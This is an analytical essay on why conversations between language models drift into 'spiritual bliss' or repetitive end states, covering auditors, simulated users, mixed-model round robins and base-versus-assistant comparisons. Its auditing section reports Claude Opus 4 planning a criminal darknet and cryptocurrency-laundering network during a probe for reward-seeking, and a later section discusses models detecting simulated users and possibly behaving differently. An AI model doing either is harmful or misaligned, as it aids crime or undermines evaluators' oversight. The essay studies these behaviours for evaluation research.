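A scripted partner's replies soon stop fitting the conversation. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) rejects exact replay because a stored answer such as "yes" or "that one" makes no sense once the model has asked a different question. *SimulatorArena* (2025) similarly criticizes benchmarks with pre-written user messages for producing unnatural and shallow conversations. The mismatch could also confound a study of end states, because a model that keeps receiving answers to questions it never asked may start discussing how strange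 the conversation is. The experimenter could mistake this for the self-absorbed talk the study was meant to explain.

The later part of a spiritual bliss run should stay coherent when replayed better than most conversations do, because a message that says "Namaste" or expresses boundless gratitude can follow almost anything.

An especially informative test would replay the partner's side of a conversation to fresh instances of Claude Opus 4, once from a run that ended in bliss and once from an equally long conversation that stayed on an everyday subject. If the instances end wherever the replayed partner does, the model mainly follows its partner. If they reach bliss in both cases, the model does so without the partner leading it there. Nobody appears to have published this test.

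### Simulated users and auditors

Safety researchers often use an *auditor*, a language model that plays the user and steers the conversation to probe another model's behaviour. The Anthropic audits mentioned earlier used this method. About 13% of them reached the spiritual bliss state, and some gave Claude Opus 4 harmful tasks. In the published example, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Claude Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. Midway through, it praised the "profound beauty" of understanding the system, and it ended with Buddhist terms and the line "The gateless gate stands open."

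This is good evidence that the state can arise without an invitation to talk freely. Bowman and Fish also report that Bowman wrote many prompts meant to produce the kind of apocalyptic prophecy found in some AI conversations posted online. He got almost none of it and kept getting bliss instead.

The drop from "most" self-play runs to 13% of audits is much harder to interpret, because the audits changed both the partner and the task. Bowman's description of how these conversations usually go suggests that the task matters a great deal. In that description, models discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, then express gratitude, and then slide into bliss. If that is right, a demanding task mainly delays the bliss, and the 13% could be the audits whose tasks finished early. Anthropic could check this by comparing when the task ended in audits with and without the spiritual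 ending.

The auditor may also have contributed. The published excerpt contains only Claude Opus 4's messages, so readers can't tell which side first turned mystical. For a separate test with 850 simulated users, Anthropic used an auditor based on Claude. If the audits also used a Claude-based auditor, they were closer to self-play than the word "auditor" suggests.

Those 850 simulated users could have provided a useful comparison, since they covered 18 types of interaction, from abuse to legal advice. But Anthropic reported only how often the model ended each type of conversation before turn 7, not how the remaining conversations developed. Few of those may have lasted long enough to reach a characteristic ending, since the model could leave at any time.

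The MATS researchers tried the simplest version of this control. They told one of two models to play a human user, expecting this to bring the conversation back to normal. At first it did, as when a Grok "user" complained about a spreadsheet and got sensible advice on pivot tables. Several turns later, both speakers were writing in capitals about fantasy football, a video-game boss and craft beer, with strings of emojis. A Claude "user" repeatedly said goodbye, exchanged heart emojis with its partner and narrated closing its laptop, but the conversation continued. The role changed what the models talked about, but it didn't stop the escalation or the repeated farewells. The transcripts are illustrative and come without counts, so they can't show whether the role made such endings less common.

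In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a model's internal activity rather than its words. They took the model's average activity when it answered as its ordinary assistant self and subtracted its average activity when it was told to play many characters from a list of 275 roles, such as ghosts, bards and consultants. The difference is a direction inside the model, and a reply's position along it indicates how much like an assistant the model is acting. This direction is relevant to spiritual endings because Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B wrote mystical, poetic prose when Lu and colleagues pushed them far from the assistant end.

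The conversations worked as follows:

1. An auditor model played a user in one of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversation, or philosophical discussion about AI.
2. Each domain had five user personas with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.
3. The tested model received no system prompt.
4. Lu and colleagues used three auditors in turn (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), so that the quirks of one could not produce the result.

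Coding and writing conversations stayed close to the assistant end, while therapy and philosophy conversations moved well away from it. This held for all three tested models (the third was Qwen 3 32B) with all three auditors. Each tested model stayed the same across domains, so what the user brought to the conversation must account for much of the difference. However, the persona and the subject changed together, and the result concerns a move away from the assistant character within 15 turns, not a spiritual ending.

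Lu and colleagues also used numerical representations of 15,000 user messages to predict the replies that followed. The latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. They conclude that the reply's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. In the notation above, p would be large and s small.

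The regression doesn't quite establish that the latest message determines how assistant-like the reply is. Users in the therapy conversations sent emotional messages at nearly every turn, so the latest message also indicates the kind of conversation and most of what came before. A script could separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier messages by putting a coding question in the middle of a philosophical exchange. If the next reply is fully assistant-like again, the latest message determines it, but if it returns only part of the way, the earlier messages matter too.

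### Do simulated users stand in for people?

Using three auditors protects against the habits of any single model, but not against habits they share. All three are assistants told to play users, and studies of simulated users have found several shared habits that could encourage the endings being studied.

Assistant models prompted to play users tend not to end the conversation when a real user would. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, told such models to stop once they had what they wanted, then compared their stopping points with those of real users. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the prompted assistants scored no higher than about 15, while a model trained on real users' messages scored 63.5. So a conversation with a prompted assistant, like one in self-play, is likely to continue past its natural stopping point, where Bowman says the slide into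 gratitude starts.

Assistants prompted to simulate users are also easily led. When the other side proposed a different topic, they abandoned their original request in roughly 11–45% of cases, compared with 2–7% for models trained to be users. The prompted assistants dropped the user role and started answering questions in 20–60% of conversations. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants tended to make worse simulated users, so switching to a stronger model may not help.

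Simulated users are also too warm. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. The simulated users generally expressed joy more often than the real users and gave much more positive feedback. The prompted ones also wrote more, averaging between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. Mutual praise is an early phase of the spiritual bliss state, so a partner that offers praise on its own is a poor control for that state.

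*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. In it, 451 people and 31 simulated users took the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. When GPT-4o simulated the user, nearly half of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among several simulated users can show that a result isn't tied to one model, but cannot replace a check with people. This applies directly to agreement among the three auditors in the Assistant Axis experiment.

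Simulated users can introduce error in either direction, so researchers can't simply subtract it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones.

Writing a more realistic prompt may not fix these problems. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Models trained to simulate users also have a mixed record. UserLM-8b was generally the most realistic in Liu and colleagues' comparison. In the customer-service tasks, it scored only 62.0, below many ordinary assistants, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

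The model may also detect that its user is simulated. Anthropic tested this with internal coding conversations. One instance of a model rewrote the user's messages from summaries, leaving the assistant's replies unchanged, and another instance judged which version of each conversation contained the real person. More capable models were better at spotting the imitation, and this ability improved faster than the ability to write a convincing one. A model that can tell its user is another model may talk as it would in self-play, even if nobody has told it that its partner is an AI. The test doesn't prove that this happens, because the judge compared two versions knowing that one was fake, whereas a model in conversation has one partner and no particular reason to be suspicious.

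All of these studies concern practical tasks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation. But the habits they describe mostly make a simulated user resemble a second copy of an assistant. So if an end state persists when a simulated user replaces the copy, that is only weak evidence that it would persist with a person. Its disappearance is more informative, provided the simulated user didn't also introduce a task. Ko and Geiping found that some models pull their partners towards their own style more strongly than others do, so a simulated user can also have the opposite effect.

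### People

The only large body of evidence on human partners comes from early testing of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an intermediate version of the model for signs of distress or extreme happiness in the model's messages. It flagged 1,787 of them (0.71%) for extreme happiness. Software then grouped the flagged conversations by cause, and 3.87% of them, or about 69, fell into a cluster about exploring consciousness, with "mutual recognition of profound philosophical insights". That is about one in 3,600 of the conversations screened.

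The figure of one in 3,600 for conversations with people is a poor baseline for self-play, where every run mentioned consciousness and most became spiritual. For several reasons, the contrast doesn't prove that the state almost never occurs with people.

The biggest problem is that Anthropic did not report how many of its 250,000 conversations were both long and free of a task. Most people come to a chatbot with a task and leave when it is done. Even when Liu and colleagues selected only conversations with at least four user turns, the average was about seven, so most ended long before the point at which self-play runs turned spiritual. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of Anthropic's conversations, or 250, were long and had no task. If all 69 flagged cases were among them, the rate would be 28%. The count of 69 is therefore consistent with this outcome being either rare or fairly common in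 long, aimless conversations.

The measured outcome also differs. The screen was for extreme happiness, not for Sanskrit, emojis or silence, so it would probably miss a conversation that had become calm and nearly empty. It could also flag a lively philosophical discussion that never became spiritual. The published table lists only example clusters, and other clusters may have contained similar material. The model was an intermediate version, which may have behaved differently from the one in the self-play runs.

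The screen shows that conversations between people and Claude Opus 4 sometimes reach the same topics, but not whether the user or the model led them there, because a user who wants to talk about digital consciousness will steer the conversation towards it.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled version of the self-play experiment with human partners. Zhou and colleagues showed that the basic design is practical by swapping people for simulated users while keeping the tasks and the agent fixed. A study of end states would start volunteers from the same opening prompts as the self-play runs and give them no task. The volunteers shouldn't know about the spiritual bliss state, because somebody who has read about it may try to produce or avoid it.

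Testing the effect of boredom would require a separate condition. Volunteers paid to stay for 30 turns would be in roughly the same position as the two instances in self-play, which can't leave either, so any difference from the self-play endings would come from how people talk. A second group could leave whenever they liked. If the spiritual ending appeared in the first group but not the second, it would mean that Claude Opus 4 can reach that ending with a person, but people normally leave first.

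## What do conversations between different models reveal?

Mixed-play allows comparisons that self-play can't, because the experimenter can change the speaker and the partner separately. A second model is also a convenient partner because the experimenter can repeat the conversation as often as needed and, unlike a simulated user, the model doesn't have to play a role.

### Splitting a self-play gap

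Suppose that models A and B talk to themselves and to each other, and a judge records how often each speaker's last messages are in the spiritual bliss state:

| Speaker | With A as partner | With B as partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two self-play rates differ by 0.8, which splits into a speaker effect and a partner effect:

speaker effect = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.1)] = 0.45

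partner effect = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.5 − 0.1)] = 0.35

The earlier split changed the speaker first, which here would give 0.4 to each of them, the speaker and the partner. Changing the partner first would give 0.5 to the speaker and 0.3 to the partner. Averaging the two results avoids an arbitrary choice of order.

The speaker effect exceeds the partner effect by 0.1, which is also the difference between the two mixed-play rates, 0.6 and 0.5. These two differences are always equal, so which effect is larger depends only on which model reaches the state more often when the two talk to each other. If the judge labels whole conversations as bliss or not bliss, the two mixed-play rates are the same number, and the gap always splits equally between the speaker and partner effects. The judge therefore has to score each speaker separately, preferably before the last few turns, when both speakers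 may be sending the same emoji.

Opposite situations can also produce equal halves. In the table below, the self-play rates stay at 0.9 and 0.1 while the mixed-play rates change. The pair term is the sum of the two self-play rates minus the sum of the two mixed-play rates.

| Situation | A with B | B with A | Speaker effect | Partner effect | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.8 |
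| The example above | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Both speakers must be A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.8 |

In the first situation, A brings any partner into the state, while in the last, A reaches it only when paired with a copy of itself. Speaker and partner effects alone would not distinguish the two situations, so researchers also need to report the mixed-play rates.

Scoring each speaker separately also matters in practice. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents pursuing social goals in conversation, first in self-play and then with partner models of various sizes. Larger partners raised the average score of the two speakers. But when the tested agent had only 3 billion parameters, its own score did not consistently improve, and the gain was mainly in the partner's score.

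### From two models to many

When only two models, A and B, talk to each other, an apparent effect of A may be a peculiarity of B. Researchers who watch children play have the same problem, because some children provoke more anger than others. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* describes a remedy, in which every child in a group of about four interacts with every other child. Psychologists call this a *round robin* and analyse it with the *social relations model*.

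Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, defines its three kinds of effect. A person's *actor effect* is their average behaviour with a variety of partners, their *partner effect* is the average behaviour they draw from others, and a *relationship effect* is whatever one person does with another beyond those two averages. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* writes the model as a sum of four parts, which for conversations between language models becomes:

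score of i with partner j = overall average + speaker(i) + partner(j) + pair(i, j)

The score could be the amount of spiritual content in model i's closing messages. The overall average covers anything that all the models do with all partners, such as a general drift towards politeness, so it can't be attributed to any one model.

People can't be their own partners, so the cells that pair someone with themselves stay empty. This makes simple averages slightly misleading, because everybody meets a different set of partners. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, gives an example with six people. Person A's scores towards the others average 5.4, the others' scores towards A average 3.4, and all 30 scores average 4.1. *ARRMA* gives the correction for a group of n:

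actor effect of A = (n−1)²/(n(n−2)) × 5.4 + (n−1)/(n(n−2)) × 3.4 − (n−1)/(n−2) × 4.1

With n = 6 this comes to 1.21, slightly less than the 1.3 by which A's average exceeds the overall average. A's partners never include A, who draws unusually low scores from others, so they were slightly better than average at drawing high scores.

Language models can fill the empty cells because, unlike people, they can talk to copies of themselves. Their self-play scores can then be compared with what the mixed conversations alone predict. Exchanging the 5.4 and the 3.4 in the formula gives A's partner effect, −0.46, so the predicted self-play score is 4.1 + 1.21 − 0.46 = 4.85. If A were a model and scored 8 in self-play, the extra 3.15 would be a pair effect, specific to A meeting a copy and not explained by its general habits as a speaker or its general influence as a partner.

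A round robin needs at least four models. Three models give six mixed-play scores, and the average, speaker and partner terms use up five, which leaves too little information to estimate pair effects. Experimenters also need to repeat each pairing, since they can't distinguish a pair effect from chance with a single run. They should also run each pairing in both orders, because only the first speaker receives the opening prompt.

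Kenny specifies numerical scores rather than yes-or-no outcomes. An experimenter who records only whether each run ended in bliss could score each pairing by the share of its runs that did. *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* extends the method to ordered categories. When a full round robin is impractical, a *block design* divides the models into two groups of at least two and pairs each model with every model in the other group. One group might contain Claude models and the other their competitors.

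Psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample from a population and ask how much people vary. Attribution concerns particular models, so it relies on the individual speaker effects, which hold only for the set of partners tested. A model can seem hard to influence merely because all its partners have little influence on other models.

### Seven models in debate

Ko and Geiping ran their self-play debates as part of a larger design that also paired different models. They paired six models with one another in all 15 possible combinations, and a seventh, GPT-4.1 nano, only with GPT-4o mini. The topics included the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon Go. The system prompt placed each speaker in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and assigned it one side of the question as an intrinsic belief. Each debate opened with a neutral message about the topic.

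For each topic, they compared a model's last response in mixed-play with its last response in self-play, using the same lists of numbers (*embeddings*) as before. Call model A's self-play end point s_A and its end point with partner B m_A. The line from s_A to s_B then runs from A's usual ending to B's. Four measures describe what happens in mixed-play:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
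| Partnerward pull on A | (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) ÷ \|s_B − s_A\|² | How far A moves along the line: 0 is no movement, 1 is level with B's usual ending |
| Dominance of A over B | pull on B − pull on A | Positive if B moves more |
| Contraction | 1 − \|m_A − m_B\| ÷ \|s_A − s_B\| | How much closer the two end points are than in self-play |
| Off-axis drift of A | distance from m_A to the line ÷ \|s_B − s_A\| | Movement that the partner's usual ending doesn't explain |

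The pull is closely related to the partner effect in the two-by-two example. Changing A's partner from A to B lowers A's rate by 0.3. The gap is 0.8, so A's pull is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and B's pull is 0.5. The average of the two pulls, 0.4375, is the partner effect's share of the gap.

Contraction averaged 23.6% over the 17 pairs that Ko and Geiping list. The list includes the pair of Grok and Qwen twice, once in each order. Counting that pair once and leaving out GPT-4.1 nano lowers the average to 21.5%. The repeated pair is a small but reassuring check on reliability, since Qwen dominates Grok by 0.227 in one order and 0.264 in the other.

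The results for each model are below. The intervals come from a *bootstrap*, which recalculates a figure many times on random resamples of the data. The last column averages the published dominance figures over each model's partners.

| Model | Partners | Pull on the model (95% interval) | Average dominance over partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.665 (0.586 to 0.742) | −0.36 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.588 (0.554 to 0.623) | −0.25 |
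| Gemini Flash | 5 | 0.540 (0.491 to 0.586) | −0.13 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.517 (0.484 to 0.551) | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.442 (0.402 to 0.483) | +0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 0.357 (0.326 to 0.388) | +0.22 |
| Claude Haiku | 5 | 0.266 (0.235 to 0.298) | +0.37 |

Ko and Geiping conclude that Claude Haiku moves least and attracts its partners most, while GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to move. They write that Haiku dominates every partner, but its interval against Qwen runs from −0.089 to 0.180, so that pairing could be even. Of the 17 dominance intervals, 13 exclude zero. Averaging the end points over all topics before measuring raises contraction to 44.0% and reverses the direction of dominance in 7 of the 17 pairs. Ko and Geiping rightly prefer to compare within each topic.

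### How much of the pull is chance?

A model can have a large partnerward pull even if its partner has no effect on it. Suppose A and B were the same model under two names, and neither responded to the other. Then s_A, s_B and m_A would be three independent draws from one distribution. Since s_A and s_B are interchangeable, m_A would on average fall halfway between them, giving a pull of 0.5. In a space with this many dimensions, the off-axis drift would be about 0.87 and the contraction about 0. Ko and Geiping's average pull of about 0.46 and average drift of about 0.82 are uncomfortably close to these values.

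The models do differ, which lowers the pull that chance alone would produce. For model A, this chance level is roughly the run-to-run variance of its end point on one topic, divided by the average squared distance between s_A and s_B. Ko and Geiping don't publish the run-to-run variance, but their figure for a model's spread across topics includes it, so we can use that figure to calculate an upper limit on the chance level. For Gemini Flash paired with Claude Haiku, the limit is about 0.10. Haiku's dominance in that pairing was 0.484, so Gemini must have moved at least 0.484 of the way towards Haiku, well above the chance level. GPT-4o mini also moved at least 0.507 of the way towards Haiku, compared with a chance level of at most 0.21.

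So Haiku's influence on these two partners is probably more than noise. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is malleable is much weaker. Nano has the widest spread of the seven, its floor could be as high as 0.55, and its measured pull of 0.665 comes from a single partner. Bootstrapping over topics can't reveal this problem, because the floor remains in every resample.

An experimenter could measure the floor directly by running self-play a second time on each topic, replacing m_A with the new end point, and recalculating the pull. Ko and Geiping did something similar for off-axis drift, using a self-play end point from a different topic. Their baseline was 0.752 and the observed drift was 0.817, so ordinary variation accounts for about nine-tenths of the drift. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the drift was below the baseline for Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano.

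Contraction has a different weakness, because the two mixed-play end points come from one conversation while the two self-play end points come from separate ones. If a debate about zoos turns to breeding programmes, both speakers' last messages will mention breeding, which brings them closer together without either model adopting the other's habits. Shuffling the pairs among repeated debates on the same topic, as described earlier, would remove this effect.

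### Are the self-play end points distinct?

These measures use self-play as their reference, so they depend on each model having a characteristic ending. The basin separation score can't be used to test this because it is always above one. The appendix contains a stricter version, equal to the original score minus one. It divides the average squared distance from a model's centre to its nearest rival's endings by the average squared distance to its own endings. Only four of the eight models score above one on this version. Nemotron scores 0.50, so Gemini Flash's endings are closer on average to Nemotron's centre than Nemotron's own endings are.

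The two models' endings still differ on average, although their ranges overlap. Gemini Flash's endings form a tight cluster, and Nemotron's form a wide one around it. From the published figures, the squared distance between the two centres is about 0.115, roughly five times what chance would produce with 20 topics.

Two further checks support the idea that the model affects where a conversation ends. Ko and Geiping gave both speakers the neutral role of "discussant" instead of assigning sides, and the conversations still ended in regions that differed by model. They also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar places. However, they present both checks as plots and give no numbers for how much the repeats varied.

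It is less clear that twenty turns of conversation created the differences. Ko and Geiping stress that the trajectories start together and then separate. But the first-turn spread is identical to four decimal places for six of the eight models, so the first point is presumably the shared opening message rather than a model's reply. If so, the trajectories would start together however much the models differed. To show that conversation drives the models apart, one would have to compare how well they separate at their first and last replies.

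The same figures raise a doubt about the word "attractor", because conversations approaching an attractor state should become more alike whatever their subject. The spread across topics shrinks from start to end for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It grows for the other five models, by a factor of 1.3 for GPT-4.1 nano and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Ko and Geiping ran for only 10 turns. This growth may not mean much, since it compares a short opening message with a full reply, but it isn't evidence of convergence.

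In the abstract of their conference paper, Ko and Geiping write that the endings depend more on model identity than on topic. Their method partly guarantees this result, because they subtracted each topic's average before comparing the endings. The subtraction is sensible for comparing models, but it removes the average differences between topics, so the adjusted data can't be used to test whether topic matters more.

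### Style, stance and theme

An embedding reflects both what a text is about and how it is worded. Language models tend to copy their partner's wording, so their embeddings are likely to move somewhat towards the partner's even if no theme passes between them. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compares model replies with randomly chosen ones and finds that models adapt to the other speaker's style, often as much as people do or more. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) finds that, in eight languages, models shift towards their users' vocabulary more than people would.

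Ko and Geiping's data show that the embeddings can miss a speaker's position. After every turn, they asked each model how far it agreed with statements about the topic. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, even as its embeddings and its partners' grew more alike.

To measure how the speakers influenced each other, they had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. They then subtracted a model's average score in self-play from its score with a given partner. Claude Haiku had the most distinctive influence. It raised its partners' *meta-commentary*, talk about the conversation itself, by 0.151 on a 0-to-1 scale, while no other model raised it by more than 0.035. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku remarked that the two speakers had stopped testing their consensus and were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical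 metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too.

This is better evidence of a partner effect on content than movement in an embedding is. Meta-commentary is also close to what Anthropic reported for its own models, whose conversations often end with discussion of being unable to finish. In Haiku's self-play, meta-commentary rose from 0.065 in the first few turns to 0.476 in the last few, so Haiku both develops the trait and increases it in its partners. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini increased flattery in their partners by 0.08 to 0.12, while Haiku slightly reduced it.

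Some changes occurred in nearly all the debates. Average agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the closing turns, while rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. In the social relations model, this shift is mostly part of the overall average. An experimenter who studied only one model would probably have attributed the shift to that model's tendency to make peace.

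The debates provide little direct evidence about the spiritual bliss state, because the speakers had a topic and, in most runs, a side to defend. One debate still came close to it. Claude Opus 4.5, debating itself, began with remarks about refining its position and by the end was writing phrases such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." Anthropic reported that the spiritual bliss pattern had disappeared by that generation. A few phrases from a selected conversation don't contradict a finding about frequency, but they suggest that the quiet ending can persist after the mystical content disappears, and that it doesn't require an invitation to talk freely.

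### Two free conversations

Mixed-play without an assigned topic is rarer, and the published examples are mostly single conversations. The MATS researchers connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Grok 4.1 Fast. Sonnet proposed that they describe a colour nobody had seen, and Grok named it "synchroil", a colour of mutual recognition between AIs. The models wrote a covenant to honour it, performed a "rite of encoding" and drafted a message meant to spread the idea to other AIs. Sonnet then objected that they were repeating their own outputs and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, and the two ended by exchanging near-identical lines of symbols, a wave emoji and the words "Synchroil rests."

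Both models seem to have contributed vocabulary. Sonnet set the experiment and supplied the vows, while the invented compound word resembles what Grok produces with a copy of itself. Sonnet also interrupted the loop, as one might expect given its habit of pulling back, mentioned earlier. But both models reached the same ending, so by the arithmetic above, this conversation can't show how much each contributed to it. A single run also can't show that the rituals are specific to this pairing. That would require repeated runs of Sonnet with Grok, and of each with other partners.

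The order of events is easier to follow in a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* prints as an example of escalation. A person wrote the first message in Kimi's name, introducing it as "another LLM" and saying the two could discuss anything. In its first reply, Claude asked whether Kimi had anything like an internal experience. Kimi answered that it had no experience resembling consciousness as humans describe it. A few messages later, Kimi was calling the two of them "a new kind of philosophical entity", and Claude was comparing them to living koans, which are paradoxical Zen riddles.

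Claude introduced the theme of inner experience, and Kimi joined in after denying that it applied. This looks like a partner effect on Kimi, but the opening message had just identified both speakers as AIs, so Kimi might have reached the same subject with a copy of itself. It would be useful for a round robin to also record which speaker first raises a theme, because this can distinguish two models whose final messages are identical.

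A reader of the MATS transcripts tried a broader comparison by compressing each file, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. The six mixed-play files shrank by a factor of 3.2 to 3.8, and self-play files for the same models by 9.7 to 15.5. The gap could mean that mixed-play prevents much of the repetition, or that the files hold different numbers of runs, which the reader's list doesn't give. A self-play file probably holds five runs from nearly identical prompts, while a mixed-play file may hold only one. Claude Opus 4.5's self-play file shrank by a factor of 11.7, about as much as GPT-5.2's, even though Opus got stuck less. Ordinary English prose shrinks by a factor of roughly three or four, so the self-play files may store the same text more than once. A fair comparison would compress single runs of equal length, with everything except the messages removed.

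## Does the tendency come from pretraining or from post-training?

Mixed-play can show that a model brings its own tendency to a conversation, but not how the model acquired it. The obvious way to find out is to compare the assistant with its base model. If the base model reaches the same end state, post-training probably didn't create the tendency. If only the assistant does, post-training created the tendency or at least brought it out.

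The theme a conversation ends on and its tendency to get stuck there may have different origins. Two base models that repeat a sentence about grocery shops for twenty messages are as stuck as two Claude instances exchanging emojis, but the content of the two conversations has nothing in common.

### Putting a base model into a conversation

An assistant receives its messages through a *chat template*, a fixed layout with special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A base model hasn't learned to use these markers. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in chat format.

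To test a base model, researchers have to write some ordinary text that a conversation could plausibly follow. No such framing is neutral, because a base model continues the kind of document that the text suggests. A page headed "Two AIs, left alone in a chat room" resembles the start of a science-fiction story, so the model tends to continue it as one. The labels "Alice:" and "Bob:" are more likely to produce small talk. Experimenters can only try several framings and report how much the conversations' endings change.

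The wrapper also makes base-model self-play identical to one model writing both sides of the conversation, if both speakers are the same base model reading the same labelled transcript. Both instances then assign the same probabilities to the next words. Assistants in self-play read two records with opposite role labels, so a difference between the base model and the assistant could come from those labels.

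### Matching the conditions

If both models get the same plain transcript, a difference in format can't explain a difference between them. But a plain transcript takes the assistant out of the setting its developer trained it for, which may cause repetition. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that 6.8% of texts generated without a chat template contained degenerate passages, often long repeated phrases averaging 186 characters. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. An assistant that repeats itself in a plain transcript might not do so in an ordinary chat, and results from one model family can't be assumed to hold for all the others.

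A better design runs the assistant both with and without its template. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this for eight pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, repeating every prompt ten times per model. The total difference then splits into two parts:

assistant in chat format − base model in plain text = [assistant in chat format − assistant in plain text] + [assistant in plain text − base model in plain text]

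The first bracket changes only the format, and the second changes only the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing the format alone switched the models between giving "As a language model" disclaimers and speaking as if they had experiences. This matters for self-play because the spiritual bliss state usually begins in conversations about experience. A researcher who compared a base model in plain text with an assistant in chat format could easily mistake an effect of the template for an effect of post-training.

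The design leaves out the base model in chat format because base models can't reliably parse that format, so it measures the template's effect only on post-trained weights. This is enough to separate the two brackets above, but not to determine how the template would affect a base model that could parse it.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* makes the comparison without this control. It reports how often certain words appeared when the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-1.7B answered introspective questions, with 50 samples per question. The base model received each question after the words "Answer the following question", and the assistant received it in chat format.

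| Word | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 15% | 35% |
| understanding | 16% | 34% |
| philosophy | under 9% | 34% |
| reality | under 9% | 31% |
| existence | under 9% | 27% |
| meaning | under 9% | 25% |

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* interprets this as post-training amplifying a way of talking that the base model already had. That fits the first two words. For the other four, the base model's rate is too low for the method to distinguish from noise, so post-training may have amplified them from a low level or introduced them. The paper also acknowledges that the comparison mixes the effects of training and format. It suggests first showing the base model a few sample questions and answers in a format that matches the assistant's. This would help, but the samples would also teach the base model a tone, and a few courteous, thoughtful answers might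 be enough to make the conversation courteous and thoughtful.

There is more direct evidence that post-training affects how conversations start. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of their reply to an open-ended prompt, whereas pretrained models don't. Most self-play experiments begin with this kind of prompt. If a model has already narrowed its choice of topic before its first word, hundreds of runs can agree on a subject before any conversation takes place.

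G. and Lindsey also measured *entropy*, the model's uncertainty about its next word. For post-trained models, it was three to four times lower when the preceding text was the model's own than when it was not. In self-play, the model also generates its partner's messages, so these might make each reply more predictable too. But they arrive under the "user" label, and the experiments compared the model's own replies with replies that someone else had started for it. It is an open question whether the effect extends to the model's own text in the user role.

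Another way to match conditions is to print the first ten messages of an assistant self-play run as a plain transcript and have both the base model and the assistant continue it. Ten messages establish what kind of document this is much better than a heading can. This would compare the two models' carry-over g in the amplification equation, while their first replies to an opening prompt would compare their bias b. If the base model drifted into bliss after message ten as readily as the assistant did, post-training would matter mainly for steering the conversation toward bliss in the first ten messages.

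### What two base models do together

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (December 2025), Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 13B, with no system prompt or chat template. The paper describes the exchange as a conversation between agents, but the experiment didn't use the chat version of Llama 2 that Meta also released.

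Each run worked like this:

1. The harness gave Mistral an opening sentence, and Mistral continued it with up to 50 *tokens* (words or parts of words).
2. Llama received only Mistral's new text and continued that.
3. The two alternated until each had written 25 times.

The 50 opening sentences came in equal numbers from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels. Maiti and colleagues read the results by hand and found that 35 of the 50 runs became repetitive. In the published example, an opening about train stations at night led to coffee shops, then to "I like to go to the local grocery store", followed by the local pharmacy, post office, library and so on. Some of the other runs changed subject abruptly, for instance to computer code or lists of numbers.

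So two models can get stuck without any post-training, without role labels and without being copies of each other. This is the best evidence that pretraining contributes to convergence, but only in the sense of getting stuck. Maiti and colleagues counted a run as converged if successive messages became nearly the same, whatever they were about. A run that repeats a list of shops and a run that repeats a line from a news report would both count, even though they ended in different places. The count of 35 therefore doesn't establish an attractor state.

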